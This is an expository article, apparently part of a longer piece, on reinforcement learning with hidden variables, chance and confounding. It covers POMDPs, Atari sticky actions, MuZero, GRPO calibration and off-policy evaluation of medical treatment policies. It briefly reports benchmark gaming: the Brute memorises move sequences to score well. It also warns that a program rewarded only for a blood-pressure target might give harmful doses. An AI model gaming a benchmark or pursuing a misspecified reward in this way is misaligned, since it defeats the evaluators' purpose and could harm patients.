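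Suppose pressure is persistent and the dog has just seen a low reading, so it believes the pressure is high with probability 0.1. For simplicity, the dog ignores the view from the window. The pressure will be high in the next period with probability 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30. The dog then either waits or presses the button, and the next reading is high.

| | After waiting | After pressing the button |
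|---|---|---|
| Chance of a high reading if pressure is high | 0.9 | 1 |
| Chance of a high reading if pressure is low | 0.1 | 1 |
| New belief that pressure is high | 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79 | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70) = 0.30 |
| Average reward for leaving without a coat | 3.76 | −2.56 |

The barometer shows the same reading whether the dog waits or presses the button, but only the reading after waiting is evidence about the pressure. A dog that kept beliefs would have no reason to press the button.

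The best action in a POMDP depends only on the current belief, so an agent can treat its belief as the state and use the methods for ordinary MDPs. This assumes the agent knows the probabilities in the formula, including the fact that the button overrides the pressure. An agent without this knowledge can give its network a record of recent observations and actions, or use a recurrent network, and learn from the rewards what is worth remembering. Schulte and Poupart compare belief states with the summaries that recurrent networks keep.

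### How hard the general problem is

Even an agent that knows all the probabilities may be unable to work out the best policy. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) compares MDPs with POMDPs. In an MDP with at most K states, K actions and K steps, a planner can find the best policy in roughly K⁴ operations. In a POMDP, the best action can depend on the entire history. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are about a trillion histories after 20 steps. Using beliefs instead of histories doesn't remove the difficulty, because the number of beliefs to consider can also grow exponentially.

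Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that exact planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) describes the idea behind the proof, which is to turn a logical formula made of clauses into a decision problem. One clause is picked at random and hidden from the agent, and then the agent and chance take turns setting the variables. The agent wins if the hidden clause comes out true. Because the agent doesn't know which clause was picked, it can be certain of winning only if it can make all of them true, which requires solving the original logic problem.

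Dobson and colleagues cite proofs that, in the worst case, it is also hard to find an approximately optimal policy, or to find the best policy that uses only the current observation. Ashton's dog also used only the current observation.

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities has to learn them, which can also take a huge amount of experience. In the worst case, the amount grows at least exponentially with the number of steps, a result that *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) credits to Krishnamurthy and others. For example, if a combination lock needs 20 presses of two buttons in the right order and gives no sign of progress, there are about a million sequences to try. A treatment would pose a similar problem if it worked only after 20 correct decisions and no test could show whether the patient was on course.

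Most real problems give some clues about the hidden state, and researchers have found conditions under which those clues are good enough. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) studies *weakly revealing* POMDPs, which exclude cases where the observations provide too little information about the hidden state. The paper proves that the amount of data needed for learning then grows only polynomially, but the computation can still be very slow.

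For planning, Golowich and others introduced a condition called *observability* in 2022. It requires that different beliefs about the hidden state always lead to noticeably different predictions about the next observation:

‖Kp − Kq‖₁ ≥ γ ‖p − q‖₁

In this formula, p and q are two beliefs, K turns a belief into probabilities for each observation, and the bars denote the total difference. Here γ measures how informative the observations are and is not the discount factor. The untouched barometer has a γ of 0.8. Pressing it lowers γ to 0, because every belief then predicts a high reading.

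Dobson and colleagues use a weaker condition called *decodability*. Under this condition, someone who sees only the current observation can guess the hidden state correctly with probability at least ρ, whatever that state is. If ρ is 0.1, the chance of at least one correct guess in 44 steps is about 99 per cent. If the time of a correct guess were known, the planner could discard all earlier history. The time isn't known, but the planner can keep a probability for each possible time, which takes far less space than a full list of histories.

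The resulting algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in *quasi-polynomial* time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. The exponent in the time bound is proportional to 1/ρ, so the bound grows quickly as the guesses get worse. If ten diseases produced identical symptoms and test results, ρ could be no higher than 0.1. The algorithm also requires the probabilities in advance, which a hospital usually doesn't have.

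### Poker, Stratego, Dota and StarCraft

Despite the worst cases, programs have mastered games in which players hide information from each other. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It computed its strategy mainly by playing against itself and reducing its regret at each decision, so its method is only distantly related to Q-learning. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the highest league of StarCraft II players in 2019. In 2022 DeepMind's DeepNash reached expert level at Stratego, in which players can't see the ranks of their opponent's pieces. DeepNash learned by self-play, without searching ahead or explicitly modeling what the opponent's pieces might be.

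The best evidence for standard reinforcement learning comes from Dota 2, a team game in which players see only part of the map. In 2019 OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions using PPO and a recurrent network, with no explicit causal model. Memory and practice were therefore enough to handle hidden variables in a long and complicated game. This result counts against the view that hidden variables alone make standard reinforcement learning fail.

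As with Atari, though, these programs could practise in the game itself, and OpenAI Five trained on about 45,000 years of play. A simulator also contains the information hidden from players, which developers can use during training. For example, AlphaStar's value estimates used the opponent's view of the game during training, although its policy never had access to it.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, examine two ways of using such information. One is to train a teacher that sees the hidden state and then train a student, which doesn't see it, to copy the teacher. They show that this can fail to produce a good policy even when the observations are informative. For instance, a teacher that knows every patient's illness doesn't need blood tests, so a student that copies it won't learn to order them. Copying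 does work if, roughly, the student can always work out the hidden state from what it has seen.

In the other approach, which is similar to AlphaStar's, the policy uses only what a player would see, but the program that evaluates its actions also uses the hidden state. Cai and colleagues developed a version that weights the hidden states by the agent's beliefs. When the observations are informative enough, this version is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy with a polynomial amount of experience and quasi-polynomial computing time.

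Training might not need a simulator if the hidden state became known afterwards. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability*, prove that learning then needs only a manageable amount of experience, even in some POMDPs that would otherwise require far too much. A biopsy or an autopsy can reveal the hidden state for some patients, but many hidden causes, such as a patient's habits at home, never become known.

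### When the world responds to the policy

In all these games, the rules stay the same whatever policy the program adopts. In an economy, however, people change their behaviour when they expect a new policy. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may therefore not hold under another, an argument now called the *Lucas critique*.

Suppose that unemployment is 6 per cent when inflation is what people expected, and that each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point. People expect 2 per cent inflation, so in years when it reaches 4 per cent, unemployment falls to 5. A central bank could correctly measure this effect by tossing a coin to choose between low and high inflation. But the experiment would not show the bank what would happen if it promised 4 per cent every year. Workers and firms would then build that rate into their wages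 and prices, and unemployment would return to 6 per cent, with inflation at 4 per cent instead of 2.

If people form their expectations only by watching past inflation, those expectations are another hidden variable, which a learner with a long memory could track. The problem is harder when people know the bank's policy, for instance because the bank announces it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies decision problems of this kind, in which rewards and transitions can depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on its action. It proves that value-based learners, such as Q-learning programs, can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one whose chosen actions are all the best available when everyone responds to that policy. The proof assumes that the learner eventually chooses its highest-valued actions and that its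 values become accurate for any policy it settles on.

A ratifiable policy can be a poor one. Bell and colleagues use the example of self-driving cars that other drivers cut off because they know the cars are careful. In a simple version based on their payoffs, a car asserts its right of way with probability p and yields otherwise. Asserting earns 10p on average and yielding earns 5 + 10p, because other drivers behave better towards a car they expect to be assertive. Yielding always earns 5 more than asserting at the same p, so a Q-learning car learns to yield every time and earns 5. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, so a car that always asserted itself would earn 10. Choosing the driving style at random each day wouldn't reveal the benefit of always asserting, because other drivers wouldn't know which style the car was using.

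Some learners never settle on a policy. For example, a guard might watch one of two warehouses each night, while thieves who know the guard's habits favour the one the guard is less likely to watch. The guard's best policy is to toss a fair coin every night. A learner that mostly takes its highest-valued action and explores occasionally can't do this, because it always favours one warehouse. The thieves go to the other, the values change, and the learner switches. Learners that choose in proportion to how good each action looks can settle on the right mixture in some problems, but Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which these also fail to settle.

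Forgetting can create a similar dependence even when nobody is responding to the policy. For Ashton's dog, leaving after a high reading is worth 5.12 if it never presses the button, but only 2.56 if it presses at every low reading. Bell and colleagues point out that problems of imperfect memory are closely related to the ones they study. The dependence would disappear if the dog remembered its presses, but perfect memory would not remove it for a central bank, because people would still react to the bank's announcements.

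Bell and colleagues think that most real situations depend only partly on the policy. Their results don't cover methods that adjust a policy directly without learning the values of actions. Bell and colleagues also suggest that a program could learn to predict the value of a whole policy instead of the values of individual actions. In the driving example, such a program could compare the 5 earned by always yielding with the 10 earned by always asserting, but it would need experience with other drivers who had already adjusted to each policy.

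## What chance outcomes change

Two patients with the same illness, records and treatment can still have different outcomes. Errors from this kind of chance shrink as a hospital adds patients, unlike errors from confounding. If the hospital in the earlier example gave the drug to 100 patients picked at random, their survival rate would usually fall within about 8 percentage points of the true 77.5 per cent. With 10,000 patients, it would usually fall within about 0.8 points.

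Standard reinforcement learning allows for chance by averaging over many results, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Backgammon provided early evidence that this works. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned the value of positions by playing against itself. After 1.5 million games, one version lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Tesauro thought the dice had helped, because they took the program into positions it would not otherwise have explored.

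When data are scarce, chance can still make the chosen option look better than it is. Suppose ten treatments all give 65 per cent survival, and a hospital tries each on 20 patients. The treatment that looks best will show about 81 per cent survival on average, because the hospital has picked the luckiest group. Q-learning has the same weakness, since its update takes the highest of several noisy estimates. More experience greatly reduces this bias. With 2,000 patients per treatment, the apparent winner would show less than 67 per cent survival on average.

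More experience doesn't help a method that assumes an action always has the same result. If the method's developers test it only on games without chance, they may never notice the flaw.

### Memorised moves in Atari

The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers. In the emulator researchers used, each game started in the same state, and the same joystick movements always produced the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that a program could therefore score well by memorising a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen.

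They demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores the sequences it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. It needs to try each sequence only once, since a repeat would give the same score. In an earlier test, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. In a different test by Machado and colleagues, it beat DQN on two of five games.

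They then added chance through *sticky actions*. At each step, the emulator has a 25 per cent probability of repeating the previous action instead of executing the program's new one. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of training, with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, no chance | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no chance | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
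| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the same joystick movements lead to different games, so the Brute rarely returns to a situation it has stored. DQN did almost as well with sticky actions as without them, which suggests it hadn't depended on memorising a fixed sequence.

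Some other ways of adding chance are weaker tests. DQN's evaluation games each began with a pause of random length, but the rest of the game remained predictable, and methods like the Brute still do well. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for RL research, recommends sticky actions, and the framework turns them on by default. They usually lowered scores in the paper's tests, but Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, still outscored DQN. Sticky actions are a mild form of chance, though, because a program can correct a repeated joystick movement a fraction of a second later. Doctors can't always reverse a chance outcome such as a patient's bad reaction to a drug.

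### Planning around a roll of the dice

Chance causes more trouble for programs that plan ahead. AlphaZero plans with the rules of the game. Its successor MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020), learns its own model from experience. The model takes a summary of the present state, s, and an action, a, and calculates a single next state:

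sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

This works for chess, where each move has one result. In backgammon, any of 21 different rolls can follow a move, but g returns the same output every time.

Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) explain the danger with a small example in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or go into a forest, where it is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly and can then hug the bear or run away. Hugging a teddy earns 1, hugging a grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. The best plan in the forest is to hug only teddies, which earns 0.5 on average, so the agent should stay at home.

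Suppose the agent's model predicts the reward for a sequence of actions, such as "enter the forest, then hug", but leaves out which bear the agent meets. In the past, the agent has hugged 95 per cent of the teddies it met and 5 per cent of the grizzlies. Those hugs earned 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.925 on average, so the model predicts about that reward for the sequence, and the agent leaves home. The bear influenced both the hug and the reward, so it is a confounder for any model that omits it. This confounding arises even though the agent chose all its own actions, because its policy used information about the bear that its model left out.

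Choosing between hugging and running at random would remove the confounding. The model would then correctly predict a value of 0.25 for hugging whichever bear appears. But it would still leave out the option of waiting to see which bear it is, so it would undervalue the forest. This would matter if staying at home were worth only 0.4.

| How the agent values the forest | Estimated value | Choice if home is worth 0.6 | Choice if home is worth 0.4 |
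|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequences, learned from its usual behaviour | 0.93 | Forest (wrong) | Forest (right) |
| Fixed sequences, learned from random behaviour | 0.25 | Home (right) | Home (wrong) |
| A separate decision for each bear | 0.50 | Home (right) | Forest (right) |

Rezende and colleagues cite MuZero as an example of a model that leaves out intermediate observations. They warn that a medical model of this kind could learn that leaving hospital makes people more likely to be healthy. To fix this, they propose giving the model an intermediate result from the agent's own calculation of each action. The agent's designers can always record this result.

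Another solution is to include chance in the plan. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County explain that backgammon players can't know which moves they will have later, because those depend on future rolls. A search therefore needs *chance nodes*, points where the program considers the possible rolls and their probabilities instead of choosing a move.

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022) describes Stochastic MuZero, which adds chance nodes to a learned model and splits each step in two. The action leads to a fixed *afterstate*, such as the backgammon board after one player has moved but before the other has rolled. A chance outcome then leads to the next state. During search, the program chooses actions at decision nodes and samples outcomes at chance nodes from the probabilities it has learned.

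The program has to discover the possible chance outcomes for itself. In backgammon it found 21, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and it outperformed the Grandmaster setting of the program GNUbg with a much smaller search. In Go it found only one, and it played as well as MuZero. It did far better than MuZero at 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. Schrittwieser, who helped develop the method, says it beat earlier 2048 programs that had been given the rules, but *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) describes the program's average score of about 510,000 as comparable to those of other learning algorithms.

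Ordinary MuZero can tolerate a little randomness. Its average Atari score barely changes with sticky actions, perhaps because it replans after every move. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as strongest where outcomes are deterministic or nearly deterministic.

Schrittwieser adds that hidden cards can also look like chance to an agent, as illness severity did in the randomised hospital. But an agent that makes several decisions can't safely treat a hidden variable as chance if the variable persists from one decision to the next, as a patient's tolerance of a drug does.

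### When luck looks like skill

Some offline methods train a *return-conditioned* policy instead of estimating the values of actions. The policy learns to predict which action the recorded decision-maker took, given the state and the total reward that followed. A user then asks for a high reward, and the policy takes the action that usually came before such a reward in the records. Decision Transformer, which uses the type of neural network behind language models, works this way.

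Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this goes wrong with two gambles and a safe option. The safe option always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The other gamble is also a bad bet and never pays exactly 1. Suppose the records contain 100 choices of each. About 150 of these choices paid 1: all 100 of the safe ones and about 50 of the gambles. A program that is asked for a reward of 1 copies those 150 choices, so it gambles a third of the time and averages

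⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17.

The program chooses the gamble because it uses only the records in which the gamble paid off, so more records wouldn't help. The safe option would have paid 1 every time. Q-learning averages the gamble's wins and losses, so it chooses the safe option.

The same mistake can occur in a hospital even if nothing is confounded. In the coin-toss trial described earlier, 3,875 of the 7,125 survivors had received the drug. A return-conditioned program with survival as its target would therefore give the drug to 54 per cent of patients. About 71.8 per cent would survive, compared with 77.5 per cent if everyone received it.

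Paster and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, these policies can reliably achieve a goal only if reaching the goal gives no extra information about what chance did:

P(sₜ | history) = P(sₜ | history, goal reached)

The history is the earlier states and actions. Winning a gamble fails the test because knowing that someone won reveals how the gamble turned out.

The ESPER method uses a neural network to sort the records into groups that reflect what the agent did but don't help to predict chance events. It then replaces each recorded return with the average for its group and trains the policy on these averages. With the gambles, each group could contain the records of one action, and a policy given a target average of 1 would choose the safe option.

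In a simplified version of 2048, where the goal was to make a 128 tile, Decision Transformer won 57 per cent of games and ESPER won 81 per cent. Conservative Q-learning, an offline method that estimates values cautiously, won 70 per cent. Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million steps of records than with 250,000. In Connect Four against a partly random opponent, ESPER averaged 0.99 out of a possible 1 and conservative Q-learning only 0.61, so estimating values doesn't guarantee good results either. But ESPER's grouping can fail if the network can't learn to predict the environment well.

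### Language models that predict uncertain results

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) studied what happens when the correct answer depends on chance, as in a laboratory experiment. Their models stated the probability of a positive result, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. A model's average reward was therefore highest when it stated the true probability.

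One of the algorithms tested was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The problem comes from the next step, which divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

Suppose an experiment has a positive result 80 per cent of the time, and the model gives two answers, 80 per cent and 90 per cent. When the result is positive, the answer of 90 earns about 0.12 more. When it is negative, the answer of 90 earns about 0.69 less. The answer of 80 is therefore better on average, since

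0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.69 = −0.04.

But after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the bolder answer scores +1 for every positive result and −1 for every negative one. Its average score is +0.6, so GRPO makes that answer more likely. An answer of 99 per cent would beat 90 per cent in the same way.

Bereket and Leskovec found this pattern in a simulation with 20 categories of question. GRPO pushed the model's answer to 99 per cent whenever the true probability was above one half, and to 1 per cent whenever it was below. They then used results from experiments with the gene-editing tool CRISPR to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether disturbing one gene would strongly affect the activity of another. With GRPO, its stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 0.29 on average.

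Removing the division reduced this error to 0.04, as did using PPO or RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. With every version, 67 or 68 per cent of predictions fell on the correct side of 50 per cent, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Bereket and Leskovec studied only yes-or-no outcomes, but they cite separate 2025 work that recommended removing the division because it distorts the weight given to easy and hard questions.

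### How many patients a trial needs

Even a method that handles chance correctly needs enough trials to average it out. Medical researchers commonly plan for 80 per cent *power*, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists. To compare survival rates p₁ and p₂, each group then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

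patients. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The term in square brackets measures how much survival varies by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients.

In the hospital example, survival is 0.775 with the drug and 0.65 without it, so the trial needs about 202 patients per group. This trial of 404 patients would lead to about 12 extra deaths, compared with 300 in the earlier trial of 10,000. If the drug raised survival only from 0.65 to 0.67, the trial would need about 8,800 patients per group.

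Game-playing programs use far more experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) reports that Rainbow needed about 18 million frames per game to reach the median human level on Atari, and the previous best method needed 70 million.

| Task | Experience |
|---|---|
| Trial to distinguish 77.5 from 65 per cent survival | About 404 patients |
| Trial to distinguish 67 from 65 per cent survival | About 17,600 patients |
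| Rainbow reaching the median human level on Atari | 18 million frames per game, or 83 hours of play |
| Usual length of Atari training, according to Machado and colleagues | 200 million frames per game, or 38 days of play |
| AlphaZero learning chess | 44 million games |

Newer programs can learn much faster. By late 2021, EfficientZero, a variant of MuZero, had passed the median human level on a smaller set of Atari games after two hours of play, or roughly 400,000 frames.

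A frame is also a much smaller unit of experience than a patient. The trial of 404 patients only shows which of two treatments is better on average, while a policy has to choose for many kinds of patient. If a hospital tested the two treatments separately on 100 kinds of patient, it would need about 40,000 patients to detect differences of 12.5 points, and about 1.8 million to detect differences of two points. It could use fewer by assuming that similar patients respond alike, but it would then have to decide which patients count as similar.

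## Whether a policy can be judged from records before it is used

A hospital that can't run a trial on thousands of patients may still have thousands of old records, which it could use to check a learned policy before trying it on anyone. This kind of check is called off-policy evaluation. The survey *Beyond Prediction* (2025) points out that online tests are rarely possible in healthcare because of the risk to patients. In such settings, the case for adopting a policy, or even for starting a trial of it, rests on off-policy evaluation.

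A reliable evaluation would catch many of the harmful policies in the critics' examples before they were used. In the hospital example, the program recommended withholding a useful drug. If the hospital could tell from its records that this would lower survival, it would discard the policy. But if the evaluation has the same error as the program's learning, the hospital will approve the policy.

### Reweighting old patients

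*Importance sampling* estimates a policy's value by giving each recorded patient a weight. A patient counts for more if the new policy would probably have chosen the same treatment and the doctors rarely chose it for similar patients. With N patients, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/N) Σₙ wₙ Rₙ, where wₙ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here Rₙ is the return of patient n, π is the new policy, π_b is the behaviour policy, and ∏ means multiplying the ratios for all of that patient's decisions.

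The probability of any history H, a full sequence of states and actions, is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probability of each action and the environment's probability of each next state. The environment's factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel when we divide one probability by the other, and only the ratios in w remain. Weighting therefore turns an average over the doctors' histories into an average over the new policy's:

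Σ_H P_b(H) × [P(H) / P_b(H)] × R(H) = Σ_H P(H) R(H)

This works only if the doctors sometimes took every action that the new policy would take.

Suppose the hospital had recorded severity and wanted to know what the survival rate would be if everyone received the drug. Doctors gave it to 10 per cent of mild patients and 90 per cent of severe ones, so each treated mild patient gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each treated severe patient gets 1/0.9 = 1.11. Untreated patients get 0. Of the treated patients, 475 mild and 2,700 severe ones survived, so the estimate is (475 × 10 + 2,700 × 1.11)/10,000 = 0.775, which is correct.

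Large weights make the estimate erratic in small samples. If a sample of ten patients included two mild patients who took the drug and survived, these two alone would put the estimated survival rate at 200 per cent. *Weighted importance sampling* avoids such results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N. This makes the estimate a weighted average of real outcomes, but introduces some bias when there are few records. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes the technique as widely used and applies it to 6,928 patients to compare an AI's recommendations with the clinicians' treatment.

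The weights also show how much information the records contain. The *effective sample size* is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

It equals N if all the weights are the same and 1 if a single patient has all the weight. For the policy of treating everyone, it is about 1,800, so the hospital's 10,000 records give roughly as precise an estimate as 1,800 patients treated under the new policy would.

### Why ten decisions leave so few records

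The effective sample can shrink exponentially with the number of decisions. If a policy always recommends one action and the doctors choose that action half the time, half of the records still match the policy after one decision, but only (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, match after ten. A hospital with 2,531 records would then have about 2.5 matching records. If the doctors agreed with the policy 80 per cent of the time, about 272 records would match after ten decisions and 29 after 20.

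Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem with exactly 2,531 records. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, they trained a program to choose doses of a sedative for intensive-care patients in Seoul, aiming to prevent delirium, a state of acute confusion. The program picked a dose every six hours, usually a lower one than the doctors gave. The effective sample for judging it was 3.33 of the 2,531 admissions, and 8 of 274 in a second set of records from Salzburg. The first figure is close to the calculated 2.5 partly by luck, since the Seoul patients averaged about 17 decisions, not ten.

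The few records that match a policy may also come from unusual patients. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman's group tested a sepsis policy on 3,855 patients and found that only 25 on average had a weight above zero. Their records averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all the patients, because a short stay offers fewer chances for the doctors' actions to differ from the policy's. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

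### Using a model to fill the gaps

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), the method whose errors Kausik and colleagues analysed, avoids the need for records that match from beginning to end. It uses the Q-learning update but replaces the best next action with the one that the policy under evaluation would take:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Since each update needs only one decision, FQE can combine the first day of one patient's treatment with the second day of another's. This is valid if the state includes everything relevant to what happens next. FQE also has to extrapolate when the policy recommends a treatment doctors rarely gave.

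Lee and colleagues used both methods. Their reward scheme subtracted a point for delirium and added one for an admission without it. The table gives the estimated returns, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the program.

| Records and method | Doctors | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, FQE | −0.051 | 0.390 (0.361 to 0.420) |
| Seoul, weighted importance sampling | 0.283 | −0.475 (−3.197 to 1.222) |
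| Salzburg, FQE | −0.436 | 0.186 (0.139 to 0.236) |
| Salzburg, weighted importance sampling | −0.251 | 0.923 (0.005 to 2.667) |

FQE clearly favours the program in both hospitals, with narrow intervals, but it gives the wrong value for the doctors, whose results are on record. In Seoul, 68 per cent of admissions passed without delirium, which corresponds to an average return of roughly 0.3 after discounting. Importance sampling gives 0.283, while FQE gives −0.051. When Lee and colleagues divided the Seoul data into five parts, FQE's value for the doctors ranged from −0.570 to 0.436, while the importance-sampling values stayed between 0.270 and 0.292. Because FQE is this unreliable for treatment that patients actually received, its values for the program are poor evidence of how the program would perform.

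The importance-sampling figures for the program are no better. The Salzburg interval extends to 2.667, although no patient could earn more than 1. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the effective samples are too small to evaluate their policy with reasonable certainty and call for larger evaluations before any prospective study.

*Doubly robust* estimators combine a model with weights. For one decision, the estimate is

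V̂ = (1/N) Σₙ [ f(sₙ, π(sₙ)) + wₙ (Rₙ − f(sₙ, aₙ)) ]

where f is the model's predicted outcome. The first term is the prediction for the new policy, and the second corrects it with the model's errors on real patients. Suppose a model of the hospital wrongly predicts 85 per cent survival for treated mild patients, instead of 95, and is right about severe ones. Its own estimate for treating everyone is 0.725. The 500 treated mild patients did 10 points better than predicted and have weights of 10, so the correction adds 500 × 10 × 0.10/10,000 = 0.05 and restores the true value of 0.775.

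If the analyst also believed that doctors had treated 20 per cent of mild patients, the weights would be 5 and the estimate 0.75. Bannon and colleagues show that the remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors, so it disappears if either the model or the weights are right.

When the hospital doesn't record severity, both the model and the weights are wrong. The model then predicts 63.5 per cent survival for anyone who takes the drug. Every treated patient gets a weight of 2, and importance sampling also gives 63.5 per cent. The model's errors average zero among treated patients, so the doubly robust estimate is the same. All three estimates are 14 percentage points too low. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four estimators side by side, which helps detect mistakes in any one of them. But Zhao (2026) warns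 in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that agreement between estimators doesn't justify the assumptions they share.

### How optimisation inflates an estimate

Even without confounding, a policy chosen for its high estimate tends to do worse than estimated, just as the luckiest of ten equal treatments looked better than it was. If a model's survival estimates are typically off by 5 points in either direction, and a policy picks whichever of two equally good treatments has the higher estimate, the policy's predicted survival will be about 3 points too high. The errors don't cancel out across many kinds of patient, because for each kind the policy picks the treatment with the more inflated estimate.

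The effect can be much larger with neural networks. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used a Korean registry to train policies that choose drugs for stroke patients. Over about 450 training runs, the learning programs' estimates for their own policies were 5 to 131 times the FQE estimates. Gottesman's group found an impossible value in their sepsis work. With discounted rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the doctors' policy was worth about 30, and saving every patient would have been worth about 50. Their model's estimate for the learned policy was 70, which would have required saving everyone and more than halving the length of stay.

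Scoring a policy with a second model is a weak safeguard against a spurious gain. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which plans sepsis treatment with a simulated patient, reports that its advantage over clinicians shrank only modestly when a different model did the scoring. However, *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) argues that neither accurate predictions nor a separately trained evaluation model rules out a spurious gain, even with data from a randomised trial. Both models can have the same error. For example, if both wrongly predict that a drug's benefit rises steadily with the dose, both will give a high score to a policy that gives everyone a dangerous amount.

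*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids this bias by scoring the policy on real outcomes that the optimiser never saw, reweighted as in importance sampling. Because the policy must not depend on the outcomes used to test it, *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) learns a new policy for each division of the data and tests it on the part left out. This measures the performance of the learning procedure rather than that of any one policy. For long treatments, though, scoring on real outcomes is again limited by the shortage of matching records.

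### Patients whose care matched the advice

Many studies make a simpler comparison, checking whether patients did better when their doctors happened to do what the program would have advised. In *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, Li, Liu and Kang (2026) trained a program to adjust the strength of herbal treatment for a bowel disease. Patients were in remission at the next visit 70.0 per cent of the time when their treatment had matched the program's advice and 59.6 per cent when it hadn't.

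The hospital example shows why this isn't evidence that the advice helps. The comparison makes the harmful policy of giving nobody the drug look 21.5 points better, because the patients whose care matched it were mostly less ill.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, by Gottesman's group, shows with real records that random dosing and no treatment can produce the same U-shaped plot that had seemed to support a learned policy for sepsis. Earlier researchers had plotted deaths against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended, and found the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. For vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure, the plots for the three policies were indistinguishable. Sicker patients received higher doses and died more often. Most doses were also small compared with the largest ones, so most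 recommendations were close to no treatment on the scale of the plot.

Importance sampling is meant to correct for such differences, but it failed in the same data. One weighted estimator ranked a policy of never treating patients above both the doctors' policy and the learned policy, because the only records that matched never treating came from patients who had needed no treatment.

The dexmedetomidine study may have a similar problem. Patients who developed delirium had received higher doses on average than those who didn't, and the program recommended lower doses. If doctors raised the dose when a patient became agitated, patients treated close to the program's advice would have less delirium even if the dose had no effect. Li and colleagues also warn that patients whose treatment matched their program's advice may simply have been better managed in other ways.

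### What to check before trusting an estimate

In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues suggest that readers of such studies ask whether the program had all the information that guided the doctors, how large the effective sample was, and whether the policy would behave as intended in use. For instance, a program rewarded only for reaching a target blood pressure might give harmful amounts of the drugs that raise it.

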